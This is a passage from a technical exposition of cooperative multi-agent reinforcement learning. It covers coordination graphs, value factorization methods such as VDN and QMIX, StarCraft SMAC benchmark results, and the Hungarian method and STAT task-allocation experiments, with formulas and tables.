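However, the resulting tables are correct only if agents interact in pairs. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, give a counterexample in which each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if an even number of agents choose 1. With three agents, four joint actions earn 1 and the other four earn 0. If the payoff were a sum of terms for pairs, both groups would have the same total, because every combination of two agents' actions occurs exactly once in each group. But their totals are 4 and 0, so no set of pair tables can describe this game. It needs one table for all three agents, and the version for $n$ agents needs a table with $2^n$ entries.

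In large tasks with many states, researchers usually specify the graph by hand, link agents that are close together, or have the agents learn the links from experience. Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026), in *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, instead gave a language model a short description of what each agent could see, and it returned a number between 0 and 1 for how closely each pair should coordinate. A neural network then used these numbers to set how much weight each agent gave to the others' observations. This improved performance on four small cooperative tasks, even with a language model of only 1.5 billion parameters. The method can also generate a new graph at regular intervals as the situation changes.

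Learned graphs can also change during a task. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated battle with 64 agents in which the learned graph had many links within groups and few between them. The groups matched the flanks of the battlefield, although the system was not given their locations, and the groups changed size as agents were eliminated. This is a single battle, so it shows that a graph can adapt but not how reliably it does so.

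Action-Graph Policies, the method that Gupta, Hare and colleagues propose, builds its own graph, so it doesn't need one in advance. The graph has one node for each action of each agent, such as "agent 3 acts", and links every node to every other. A neural network learns how much weight to give each link. Each agent receives a summary of how its options relate to the other agents' options before it chooses, and then all the agents act at once.

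Gupta and colleagues report success rates of 80–95% for this method on two coordination games, compared with 10–25% for other methods. In both games, six agents each receive a private random number between 0 and 1 and decide whether to act. The team earns 1 if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act, and loses 1 otherwise. The second game adds a penalty of 0.5 when two agents act and their numbers are within 0.1 of each other. The correct pair still earns at least 0.5, so the right answer stays the same, but agents can learn from the penalty that acting is risky.

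The 10–25% range probably refers to the second game, where the new method stayed at about 96% while the others fell sharply from their success rates in the first game. The range doesn't fit the first game, where the new method succeeded 95.7% of the time and the others between 23.2% and 45.0%.

The main reason for the difference is information. An agent that sees only its own number can do little better than act when the number is above some threshold. If all six agents use the same threshold, the best one is 2/3, and exactly two of them act with probability

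$$\binom{6}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^2\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^4 = 0.329$$

In the new method, each agent's summary draws on what all six agents have observed, so the agent can tell whether its own number is among the top two. With the links between agents removed, performance fell to about the level of independent learners. The best of the other methods, deep coordination graphs, also lets agents exchange messages before acting, which may be why it reached 45%.

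These games have only 64 joint actions, so they don't test the method on large teams. The computation it needs grows with the square of the total number of individual actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 points and about 2,500 links, counting both directions, and doubling the team would quadruple the links. This takes far less computation than searching every joint action, but unlike variable elimination, the method doesn't guarantee finding the best one.

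## Controlling a squad in StarCraft

In 2021, a team of 27 separate agents learned to win a battle in the video game StarCraft II more than 90% of the time, although a squad of that size has about 10⁴² joint actions. The battle is part of SMAC, a benchmark introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019).

A separate agent controls each fighter on the learning side. Each agent sees only its fighter's immediate surroundings, cannot shoot as far as it can see, and cannot send messages. The game's built-in program controls the enemy. The team wins if it kills every enemy before time runs out. All the agents share one reward, which depends on the damage they do, with bonuses for each kill and for winning. During training, the learning algorithm can use the full state of the battlefield.

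In the largest of the 14 battles, 27 marines face 30. A marine can move in four directions, attack any of 30 enemies, stop, or do nothing, which makes 4 + 30 + 2 = 36 actions. The squad therefore has

$$36^{27} \approx 1.05 \times 10^{42}$$

joint actions, while 27 separate lists of action values hold only 27 × 36 = 972 numbers.

The number of joint actions available at any moment is smaller. Only dead marines can take the "do nothing" action, so a squad with no losses has at most 35²⁷, or about 5 × 10⁴¹, joint actions. Marines can attack only enemies within range. If no marine has an enemy in range, each has at most five actions and the squad has at most 5²⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁸, joint actions.

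A central controller with one output per joint action is impossible for a squad this size. Even in SMAX battles with five fighters, such a controller needed far more memory than independent learners. The two main ways around this are to build the team's value from the 27 separate lists or to let the agents choose one after another.

### Building the team's value from individual values

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, assume that the value of a joint action is approximately a sum:

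$$Q_{tot}(\tau, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is everything agent $i$ has seen and done so far, and $\tau$ is the collection of these histories. Their method, VDN, adds up the values of the actions the agents took, compares the total with the team's reward plus the discounted future value, and adjusts all the individual values together to reduce the error, without a separate training target for each $Q_i$. Amato points out that the max in the Q-learning formula also splits into one max per agent, so each agent can find its own. For the marines, that means 27 searches, each through 36 action values.

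QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe, allows more than sums. A mixing network combines the individual values into the team's value under one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. The mixing network meets this condition because none of its weights is negative. Other networks set these weights from the full state, so an agent's value can matter a lot in one situation and very little in another. The agents don't need any of these extra networks after training.

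Under this condition, the agents can find the best joint action by each maximizing its own value. If we take any joint action and replace each marine's action in turn with the one that has the highest value on its own list, the team's value cannot fall at any step. After 27 replacements, every marine has its highest-valued action, and the team's value is at least as high as at the start. This works from any starting point, so no joint action can have a higher value than this combination.

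In the 27-marine battle, Samvelyan and colleagues' version of QMIX won 49% of the time, while VDN never won. Both methods used 36 values per marine, so the difference must come from how they combined these values and from QMIX's use of the full state.

Two small games from Rashid and colleagues show what each method cannot represent. In each game, two agents each choose one of two actions, here called hold and attack. The fitted values minimize the squared error when all four joint actions are equally common.

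| Joint action | First game: payoff | Closest sum | Second game: payoff | Closest monotonic mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | 0 | −1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Hold, attack | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Attack, hold | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Attack, attack | 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 |

In the first game, switching to attack adds 1 if the partner holds and 7 if the partner attacks. VDN sums the agents' individual values, so switching must add the same amount in both cases, and VDN undervalues the best joint action as a result. QMIX can match the payoffs exactly because attacking is better whatever the partner does.

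VDN still picks the right joint action in this game, but its error can cause a mistake earlier in a longer task. Rashid and colleagues let one agent first choose between this game and another that always gives a reward of 7. VDN estimated the value of this game at about 6.5, so the agent chose the other one. With QMIX, the agent chose this game, where the right joint action gives a reward of 8.

In the second game, each agent should hold if its partner holds and attack if its partner attacks. A monotonic mix cannot represent this, because it must rank each agent's actions in the same order whatever the partner does. It still finds the best joint action, since merging the three low payoffs reduces accuracy only slightly.

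With larger penalties, a monotonic mix can miss the optimum altogether. Suppose each of two agents can charge, hold or retreat. The team earns 8 if both charge, −12 if only one does, and 6 if neither does. The monotonic mix closest to these payoffs assigns −8, the average of one 8 and four −12s, to all five joint actions that involve charging. It assigns the other four their correct value of 6, so the agents never charge. The same problem occurs in the climbing game, but here it affects a method that trains with every agent's information.

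Researchers later tried to overcome this restriction. QTRAN can represent many more payoff patterns, but its exact version has to satisfy a condition for every joint action. The practical version uses penalties instead, and Samvelyan and colleagues found that it learned far more slowly than VDN and QMIX in a battle with five fighters on each side and never did well in one with eight on each side. MAVEN keeps the monotonic mix but gives all the agents a shared signal at the start of each battle, so that they explore the same plan. Rashid and colleagues report that this helped considerably in some battles.

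### Values for pairs and larger groups

Another option is to give small groups of agents their own values. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this on one-step games, including the six-agent climbing game described earlier. They used four kinds of grouping:

- single agents
- random groups of two or three, with each agent in only one group
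- random groups of two or three that could overlap
- every possible group of two or three

They trained the groups' networks in two ways. In the first, the groups' values had to add up to the payoff. In the second, each group learned to predict the whole payoff by itself. When each group is a single agent, the first method is VDN and the second is independent Q-learning. As in the earlier test, they also trained one network for the whole team and gave every method 100,000 random examples.

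The table shows how many of the best joint actions two of these methods identified in games with six agents.

| Game | What earns the most | Joint actions | Best ones | Found by whole-team network | Found by sum over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Splitting evenly between two actions | 64 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Platonia | Exactly one agent sending a message | 64 | 6 | 6 | Favours sending none |
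| Climb | Everyone choosing one risky action | 729 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty | Everyone choosing the same one of two risky actions | 729 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Firefighting | Spreading out over burning houses | 8,192 | 779 | 656 on average | 779 |
| Aloha | Sending radio messages without disturbing neighbours | 64 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Assigning values to pairs of agents works well in the dispersion game because an even split has the most pairs that choose differently. A three–three split has nine such pairs, a four–two split has eight, a five–one split has five, and a unanimous choice has none. Adding up the pair values therefore ranks all the joint actions correctly. Values for single agents cannot do this, since both actions are equally good on average. VDN, which adds up single-agent values, identified only about five of the 20 best joint actions.

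In the six-agent Platonia game, the team earns 6 if exactly one agent sends a message and nothing otherwise. If the other five agents choose at random, sending earns an average of 6 × 1/32, or about 0.19, because it succeeds only when nobody else sends. Staying silent earns 6 × 5/32, or about 0.94. Because silence has the higher average, VDN keeps every agent silent, and the team earns nothing. With $n$ agents, the average reward for silence is $n-1$ times the average for sending. Groups of two, three or four didn't solve the six-agent game, and only some of the methods with groups of five did.

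Larger groups were not always better. Pairs succeeded in the climb game, but the sum over all groups of three gave the best joint action a large negative value. In the penalty game, no grouping, even groups of five, found either of the two best joint actions.

The whole-team network fell behind as the team grew. With twelve agents, the dispersion game has 4,096 joint actions, of which 924 are optimal. The sum over pairs identified all 924, while the whole-team network identified 210 and VDN 186. The whole-team network had about 24 examples of each joint action, so, as in the climb game, a shortage of examples doesn't explain this failure. The firefighting game with nine agents is better evidence that the growth in joint actions itself causes problems. It has 524,288 joint actions, so 100,000 examples could cover at most a fifth of them. The sum over pairs still identified all 17,682 optimal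 ones, while the whole-team network identified 2,556.

Storing a value for each joint action of every pair of the 27 marines would take 351 × 1,296 = 454,896 numbers, which is easy to store. But the marines could no longer choose their actions independently, and would have to search a coordination graph that links every marine to every other.

### Choosing one action after another

The other way round the count is for the marines to choose in turn, each knowing the earlier choices. In symbols, the probability of a joint action is

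$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The squad makes 27 choices, each among 36 options, instead of one choice among 36²⁷. Any joint policy can be written this way, including the shared coin toss that lets two robots pass each other in a narrow aisle.

A result called the multi-agent advantage decomposition shows how such a team can improve. The advantage of a joint action, $A(s,a)$, is how much more it is expected to earn than the team's current policy. It is a sum of one term per agent:

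$$A(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_i)$$

Each term $A_i$ is the change in expected reward when agent $i$ fixes its action, given the earlier agents' choices and assuming the later agents follow the current policy. The intermediate values cancel when we add the terms, so the formula is exact.

In the climbing game, for example, the average payoff is −3.4 if both agents choose at random. If the row agent fixes its action at low, the average rises by 5.1 to 1.7. If the column agent then also chooses low, the payoff rises by another 3.3 to 5. The two gains add up to the total improvement of 8.4. In general, if no agent chooses an action with a negative advantage, the joint action is at least as good as the current policy, but it may still fall short of the team optimum, which is 11 in this game.

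Agents that choose in turn can still reach 11 with more training. When the row agent tries high, the column agent knows this and can learn that high is the best reply. The row agent then learns that high leads to 11, instead of averaging over all its partner's possible replies. In larger teams, though, later agents have to learn good replies to a huge number of possible earlier choices.

Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025), in *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, describe this as moving the explosion from actions to states. Their "supervisor" assigns an action to one agent at a time, and the team acts when the list is complete. The supervisor's state includes the partly filled list, so the number of states becomes

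$$|S'| = |S| \sum_{i=0}^{n} |A|^i$$

where $|S|$ is the original number of states and $|A|$ is the number of actions per agent. For six agents with five actions each, every original state becomes 19,531 states, which is more than the 15,625 joint actions the method avoids. The approach relies on neural networks being better at handling many possible inputs than many possible outputs.

Aso-Mollar and Onaindia tested the supervisor on three tasks with up to ten agents. Its best run on each task was optimal, but its average was often poor. The worst results came from a road junction where cars could only drive or brake, and each collision deducted 10 points. Four cars had only 16 joint actions, yet the average reward was −1,860, compared with −0.34 in the best run. They suspect that their method works best when agents can act fairly independently. They didn't compare it with a controller that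 chooses joint actions directly, so we can't tell from these experiments how much the change helped.

DeepMind's AlphaStar used a similar idea in 2019 to play the full game of StarCraft II. It built each command in stages, choosing first what to do, then which units should do it and where. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a fully centralized player that reached grandmaster level and could beat professionals. Because a single player commanded the army, AlphaStar didn't have to coordinate separate agents with private observations.

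The Multi-Agent Transformer also generates the agents' actions one at a time. During training it can process them all at once, because the actions are already recorded, but during a battle it has to generate them in sequence. It also breaks the original benchmark's rule that each marine must act only on its own observations.

The transformer also compares every agent with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the team's size. Sable, a network from 2025, replaces these comparisons with a running summary. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and its developers ran it with more than a thousand agents. It still chooses the agents' actions one after another.

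### Working out who earned the reward

Even with only 36 values to learn, a marine has to work out how much of the team's reward came from its own action, which is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose each marine's contribution to the reward varies by about 1 around its average, independently of the others. The total contribution of a marine's 26 teammates then varies by about $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.1. An independent learner cannot separate this variation from the effect of its own action, so it needs about 26 times as many trials to detect the same difference between two actions as it would with a single teammate. The number of trials grows in proportion to the size of the team, far more slowly than the number of joint actions, but the increase is still a serious problem.

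VDN reduces this problem by learning all the contributions together. If one marine's action earns extra reward, that marine's term in the sum can account for it, so the others' values don't need to change. This works best when the contributions are additive.

Sunehag and colleagues also describe a "lazy agent" problem. Suppose two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes a better shooter. The weaker player's shots usually lead to fewer goals, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. In the researchers' experiments, this happened when one controller learned for both agents. VDN did better than both central control and independent learning, but every test had just two agents. The researchers expect credit assignment to get harder in larger teams, because most of the reward is then unrelated to what any given agent does.

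A method called COMA estimates each agent's contribution more directly. It compares the agent's action with the alternatives while keeping the teammates' actions fixed:

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid \tau_i)\, Q(s, a_i', a_{-i})$$

The second term is the average value of the actions agent $i$ might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take them. For the squad, this requires 36 values per marine, or 972 in total. These values are useful only if the central critic estimates them accurately. In Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, COMA won none of the 27-marine battles and did better than independent Q-learning in only one of the 14 scenarios. They attribute its poor results to learning only from recent battles, while the Q-learning methods can reuse old ones.

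### Why simpler methods did well

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reported that independent learners unexpectedly beat QMIX in three of the hardest battles. The agents learned with independent PPO, in which each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations. They shared network weights but had no model of what their teammates would do.

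PPO limits how much each policy changes in an update. If a marine attacks with probability 0.5, raising this above 0.6 brings no further gain in the same update. Without the limit, the agents performed poorly in all six battles tested, and a lower learning rate didn't fix this. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the limit reduces non-stationarity, since each agent's teammates change more gradually. The limit may be less effective in large teams, because if 27 marines each make an action 20% more likely, the probability of the joint action rises by a factor of 1.2²⁷, or about 137.

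They also found that independent PPO did much better than multi-agent PPO, which has a central critic. The comparison changed when Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, gave the central critic each agent's own information as well as the overall state. For example, in a battle where six fighters hold a narrow corridor, multi-agent PPO won 0% of games in the earlier tests and independent PPO won 80%. In the later tests, both won at least 98%. The central critic only estimates how well the battle is going, so it needs just one output, however many joint actions there are.

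The table gives Yu and colleagues' win rates for five battles, with the largest possible number of joint actions in each.

| Battle | Joint actions | QMIX | Independent PPO | Multi-agent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 4,900 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 7.5 million | 9% | 84% | 88% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 2 × 10¹² | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| 25 marines against 25 | 2 × 10³⁷ | 86% | 100% | 100% |
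| 27 marines against 30 | 10⁴² | 39% | 70% | 94% |

The number of joint actions predicts these results poorly. QMIX won 86% of the battles with 25 marines but only 9% of those with six hydralisks, which have far fewer joint actions. The strength of the enemy may instead explain the difference, since the 25 marines face an equal number of opponents and the six hydralisks face eight.

The central critic made the biggest difference in the 27-marine battle, where multi-agent PPO won 94% of games and independent PPO won 70%. Multi-agent PPO won 86% with a different version of the critic's input. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, both methods scored about 24 out of 25. With five players, multi-agent PPO averaged 23.0 and independent PPO averaged 20.8. Sharing information during training may therefore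 become more useful as teams grow, even when the agents choose their actions separately.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that the hard StarCraft battles they tested don't contain the kind of trap found in the climbing game. They found that independent PPO and many factorization methods did fall into this trap in a hunting task that penalized failed cooperation. They suggest that the battles may lack the trap because they break a difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. For example, one marine can start shooting, and the others can see which enemy is losing health and join in, so they don't all have to pick the same target at the same instant.

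Ellis and colleagues found another reason why the battles demand less coordination than they seem to. They trained agents that saw only the time and their own identity number, so the agents could only follow a fixed script. These agents still won often in the 27-marine battle, though less often than agents that could see the battlefield. The scripted agents failed to learn a good policy in only four battles, which had between five and eight fighters. Finding a good script still takes training, but once the agents have one, they don't need to react to one another.

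Ellis and colleagues therefore built a new version of the benchmark, SMACv2, with random starting positions and random mixes of fighters. Scripts no longer worked. Independent and multi-agent PPO performed almost identically, and the difficulty stayed about the same as equal teams grew from five to ten to twenty fighters on each side, although the maximum number of joint actions rose from 161,051 to about 2 × 10²⁸. Adding three enemies to the battles with twenty fighters multiplies this number by only about nine, but win rates in those battles were very low.

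Hiding information made coordination much harder without changing the number of joint actions. In one set of SMACv2 battles, six agents fought five enemies and had at most 1.8 million joint actions. When every agent could see all the enemies within its normal range, QMIX and multi-agent PPO came close to solving some of the battles. When only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it, both methods had low win rates. Win rates barely improved when each of the other agents also had a 50% chance of seeing the enemy.

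## Assigning agents to tasks: the STAT experiments

Twenty robots can share out twenty jobs, one each, in 20! ways, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that scored a billion of these matchings per second would need 77 years to try them all. The Hungarian method, which Kuhn described in *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* in 1955, finds the best one in a number of steps of the order of $n^3$, which is 8,000 for twenty robots. (Kuhn chose the name because two Hungarian mathematicians, Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, had already worked out the main ideas.)

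### Why a planner can find the best matching

The method works because the score of a matching is a sum. Each robot has a rating for each job, and the team's score adds up the ratings of the pairs in the matching. For example, three robots might have these ratings for three jobs:

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Robot 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Robot 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

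All three robots do best at job A. A greedy planner, which always takes the highest rating still available, would give A to robot 1, C to robot 2 and B to robot 3. That scores 9 + 6 + 3 = 18.

The Hungarian method also looks for a limit that no matching can exceed. It gives each robot $i$ a number $u_i$ and each job $j$ a number $v_j$, chosen so that the two add up to at least the pair's rating $r_{ij}$:

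$$u_i + v_j \ge r_{ij} \quad \text{for every robot } i \text{ and job } j$$

A matching uses every robot and every job exactly once, so its score cannot exceed the sum of these numbers. The method lowers this sum until the score of some matching equals it.

1. It starts with each robot's highest rating, 9, 8 and 6, and gives every job 0, so the limit is 23. It then looks for pairs whose numbers add up to exactly their rating. All three robots have such a pair with job A and with no other job, so only one of them can have a job.
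2. It lowers each robot's number by 1 and raises job A's by 1, which brings the limit down to 21. Robot 1 now also has an exact pair with job B, since 8 + 0 = 8. Two robots can have jobs, but robots 2 and 3 both still need A.
3. It lowers each robot's number by 1 again and raises the numbers of A and B by 1. The limit is now 20, and robot 2 has an exact pair with job C. Robot 1 can take B, robot 2 can take C and robot 3 can take A, which scores 8 + 6 + 6 = 20.

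No matching can score more than 20, so this one is the best. We can check that limit by looking at just the nine ratings. For twenty robots, checking 400 ratings would show whether a limit holds for all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings.

The jobs' final numbers, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, work like prices. Net of these prices, robot 1 does equally well with A or B, robot 2 does equally well with A or C, and robot 3 does best with A. Each robot can therefore have a job that is at least as good for it as any other, though robots 1 and 2 still need a rule for breaking ties. Robots can also find such prices without a central planner, by bidding against one another in an auction.

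Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, used the Hungarian method to match 300 robots to 300 jobs in less than a second on a 700 MHz Pentium III, although there are about 10⁶¹⁴ possible matchings. They point out that many robot teams nevertheless used the greedy method, which always achieves at least half of the best possible score and may do much better on typical problems. If jobs arrive one at a time and robots can't switch, the greedy method guarantees only a third of the best possible score, and no other method can guarantee more without knowing which jobs are coming.

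### Changes that make the problem hard

A seemingly small change to the problem can stop the planner from using this shortcut. Gerkey and Matarić list several changes that make the problem NP-hard.

When a job needs several robots, a group's rating for that job is not generally the sum of its members' ratings. If the job requires a device that nobody in the group has, the group's rating is zero, however capable its members are. Twenty robots can form 1,048,575 groups, and each could have its own rating for every job. The planner may be able to rule out most groups, for example by only considering robots that are close together.

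The problem is also NP-hard if there are more jobs than robots and the planner must schedule each robot's jobs, or if the time or energy a job takes depends on what the robot did before it. For example, a robot exploring a building has a shorter drive to a room if it has just visited the one next door. Even with a single robot, finding the best order in which to visit the rooms is the travelling salesperson problem, which is NP-hard.

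These changes make planning harder even if the number of joint actions stays the same, because the planner can no longer add up one fixed rating for each robot-job pair.

### Letting the agents choose

In STAT, the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed, agents learn to choose tasks themselves, without a planner. Cardei, Landers and Doryab introduced it in *Coordination Matters* as a general version of an earlier simulation in which emergency responders tag disaster victims.

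The agents all start at the same point on a rectangular map with tasks scattered across it. Each agent chooses a task, travels to it, works on it for a fixed number of steps and then chooses another. It cannot switch tasks on the way. The agents are identical, see the whole map and don't block one another. A run ends when the team has finished every task or runs out of time.

An agent can idle, move, work, or select one of the $m$ tasks, so it has $m + 3$ actions in total. A mask hides the actions that are invalid at each step. A travelling agent can only move. An agent choosing a task can only select one that nobody has taken or finished, and it cannot idle while any such task remains. The agents therefore don't have to learn which actions are valid, and mainly have to learn how to divide the tasks.

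If two or more agents select the same task in the same step, the closest one keeps it, with ties going to the agent with the lowest number. The others idle for that step and choose again in the next.

The number of possible joint assignments at step $t$ is

$$m_t^{\,n_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the number of tasks still open and $n_t$ is the number of agents that are choosing. With five agents and 25 tasks, the first decision has 25⁵ = 9,765,625 possibilities. If all five agents choose different tasks, nobody chooses again until one of them has finished. That agent then chooses alone from 20 tasks, so there are only 20 possibilities.

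STAT has two of the features that make planning NP-hard: there are more tasks than agents, and travel times depend on where an agent has just been. But clashes in any one step would be easy to avoid, because every agent sees everything. Each could run the same assignment calculation, break ties in the same way and take its own part of the answer. Gerkey and Matarić describe robot football teams that did almost exactly this, with each robot broadcasting how well it could fill each role and then running the same calculation as the others. Clashes in STAT are therefore a failure of learning, unlike the mistakes in the tiger problem, which happen because neither agent knows what the other has heard.

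The one exception is at the end of a run, when even a perfectly coordinated team would sometimes clash. Agents can't idle while tasks remain, so two agents that become free when only one task is left both have to select it.

### What the experiments measured

Cardei and colleagues recorded the total reward, which they call the return, and several measures of how the agents worked together. An assignment conflict occurs when more than one agent selects the same task in the same step. Forced idling is the number of agents that lose such a conflict and have to idle. If three of five agents select one task and the other two select another, there are two conflicts and three agents idle. If all five select the same task, there is one conflict and four agents idle. The researchers divided both numbers by the number of decisions in the run.

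They also measured throughput, the number of tasks finished per step, and assignment diversity, the number of different tasks the agents keep after the conflict rule is applied. In the published results, diversity per agent is within about 2% of throughput per agent. We should expect this if the researchers averaged diversity over all the steps of a run, since agents keep each task exactly once. The diversity figures therefore add almost nothing to the throughput figures.

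The experiments used nine configurations. The last column gives the number of possible assignments at the first decision.

| Agents | Tasks | Map | Training steps | Assignments at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 × 3 | 2 million | 216 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 × 6 | 2 million | 216 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 × 6 | 2 million | 1,728 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 × 6 | 2 million | 248,832 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 × 15 | 20 million | 9.8 million |
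| 5 | 25 | 50 × 30 | 20 million | 9.8 million |
| 5 | 50 | 50 × 30 | 20 million | 313 million |
| 5 | 100 | 50 × 30 | 20 million | 10 billion |
| 9 | 25 | 50 × 30 | 20 million | 3.8 trillion |

Nine learning methods took part, and each trained five times with different random seeds:

- **Central control:** DQN, a Q-learning network with one output per joint action, and FDQN, which has a separate list of outputs for each agent.
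- **Team values built from individual values:** VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which the StarCraft researchers also used.
- **Policy learning with a central critic:** multi-agent PPO and MAA2C, a simpler relative that doesn't limit the size of each update.
- **Independent learning:** independent Q-learning and independent PPO.

DQN ran only on the first three configurations because its output layer grew too large. If we count all $m + 3$ actions for each agent, three agents have 729 joint actions with six tasks and 3,375 with twelve. On the 10 × 6 map, this increase halved DQN's training speed, from 327 steps per second to 164. The next configuration, with five agents and twelve tasks, would have needed 759,375 outputs, and the last about 10¹³.

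FDQN, described in *Factorized Deep Q-Network for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Victim Tagging* (2025), avoids this with a single network that first processes the whole situation and then splits into one branch per agent. Each branch rates only that agent's actions, so nine agents with 25 tasks need 9 × 28 = 252 outputs. Its training time grew slowly. On the largest map, training five agents took 11.8 hours with 25 tasks and 17.8 hours with 100 tasks, while training nine agents with 25 tasks took 16.0 hours.

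The drawback is that two branches can pick the same task, as two separate agents can. With three agents on the 10 × 6 map, FDQN had 0.199 conflicts per decision with six tasks and 0.143 with twelve, while DQN had 0.080 and 0.120.

DQN had some avoidable conflicts even though one controller chose for every agent, because a central controller avoids sending two agents to the same task only if it has learned that doing so is worse. The difference is small, since the losing agent wastes only one step. Each step subtracts one point from an agent's reward, while a run with three agents and six tasks earns about 200 points in total.

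### More tasks, more agents and larger maps

On the 50 × 30 map with five agents, increasing the number of tasks from 25 to 100 multiplied the number of possible assignments at the start by 4⁵ = 1,024, but conflicts became less frequent with every method. MAA2C's conflicts fell from 0.074 to 0.016 per decision. Increasing the number of agents from five to nine, with 25 tasks, multiplied the number of possible assignments by 25⁴ = 390,625, and MAA2C's conflicts doubled to 0.148 per decision.

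The table gives conflicts per decision on this map. Independent PPO had the same results as multi-agent PPO.

| Method | 5 agents, 25 tasks | 5 agents, 50 tasks | 5 agents, 100 tasks | 9 agents, 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.148 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 0.089 | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.181 |
| FDQN | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.025 | 0.209 |
| VDN | 0.107 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.176 |
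| QMIX | 0.108 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.173 |
| QTRAN | 0.140 | 0.110 | 0.088 | 0.185 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.101 | 0.173 |

A short calculation, which is not in *Coordination Matters*, suggests why the two kinds of growth had opposite effects. Suppose $n$ agents each choose one of $m$ tasks at random. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of agents, and each pair has a chance of $1/m$ of choosing the same task. The expected number of clashing pairs is therefore

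$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

With five agents and 25 tasks, this is 10/25 = 0.4. With 100 tasks it falls to 0.1, because the agents have more tasks to choose from. With nine agents and 25 tasks it rises to 36/25 = 1.44. Adding either tasks or agents increases the number of joint actions, but adding tasks makes clashes less likely, while adding agents makes them more likely.

The formula predicts the direction of the changes but not their size, partly because conflicts per decision also depend on how often agents choose alone. After the first few steps on a large map, agents mostly finish at different times, so each additional task usually adds one decision by a single agent. If every step in which at least one agent chooses counts as a decision, a run with 25 tasks has a little over 20 decisions and a run with 100 tasks has nearly 100. MAA2C's rates then work out to about 1.6 conflicts per run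 in both cases, so its rate seems to have fallen mainly because agents made more decisions alone.

This total is also higher than random choice would produce at the start, when five agents choosing among 100 tasks would form only 0.1 clashing pairs on average. The agents all start at the same point, so the same nearby tasks probably look best to all of them. For some other methods, such as VDN, the rate fell so little that the total must have risen. Cardei and colleagues also report that the total number of conflicts generally rose as they added tasks.

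Another reason is that each conflict counts once in the conflict rate, however many agents it involves. With independent Q-learning, the conflict rate barely changed when the team grew from five to nine agents, from 0.164 to 0.173, but forced idling almost doubled, from 0.328 agents per decision to 0.615. In the larger team, each conflict idled three or four agents for a step instead of two, because more agents were choosing the same task.

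The extra agents still made the team faster, but throughput grew by a smaller percentage than the team did. With MAA2C, going from five to nine agents, an 80% increase, raised throughput by 54%. On the 10 × 6 map with twelve tasks, going from three to five agents raised throughput by 32%, but the return fell slightly, from 513 to 507. The larger team finished sooner, but each agent lost a point at every step, and the total number of agent-steps rose from about 88 to about 111.

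The largest team had only nine agents, so the experiments can't show how quickly conflicts would increase in a much larger one. For 20 agents choosing at random among 25 tasks, the formula gives 7.6 clashing pairs.

Larger maps mainly made the team slower. With five agents and 25 tasks, doubling the length and width of the map reduced MAA2C's throughput from 0.339 tasks per step to 0.176. The number of possible assignments stayed the same, and conflicts fell slightly, from 0.109 per decision to 0.074. Longer journeys probably spread out the times at which agents finished, so fewer of them chose tasks at the same time. With three agents, moving from the 5 × 3 map to the 10 × 6 map also reduced throughput, but no method's conflict rate changed significantly.

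### Similar returns, different coordination

Cardei and colleagues compared every pair of methods within each configuration, which gave 276 comparisons. In 121 of these, the two average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of the 121, one method had at least twice as much forced idling as the other, and in 31, one method had at least twice as many conflicts. Nine pairs differed at least fivefold on one of the two measures.

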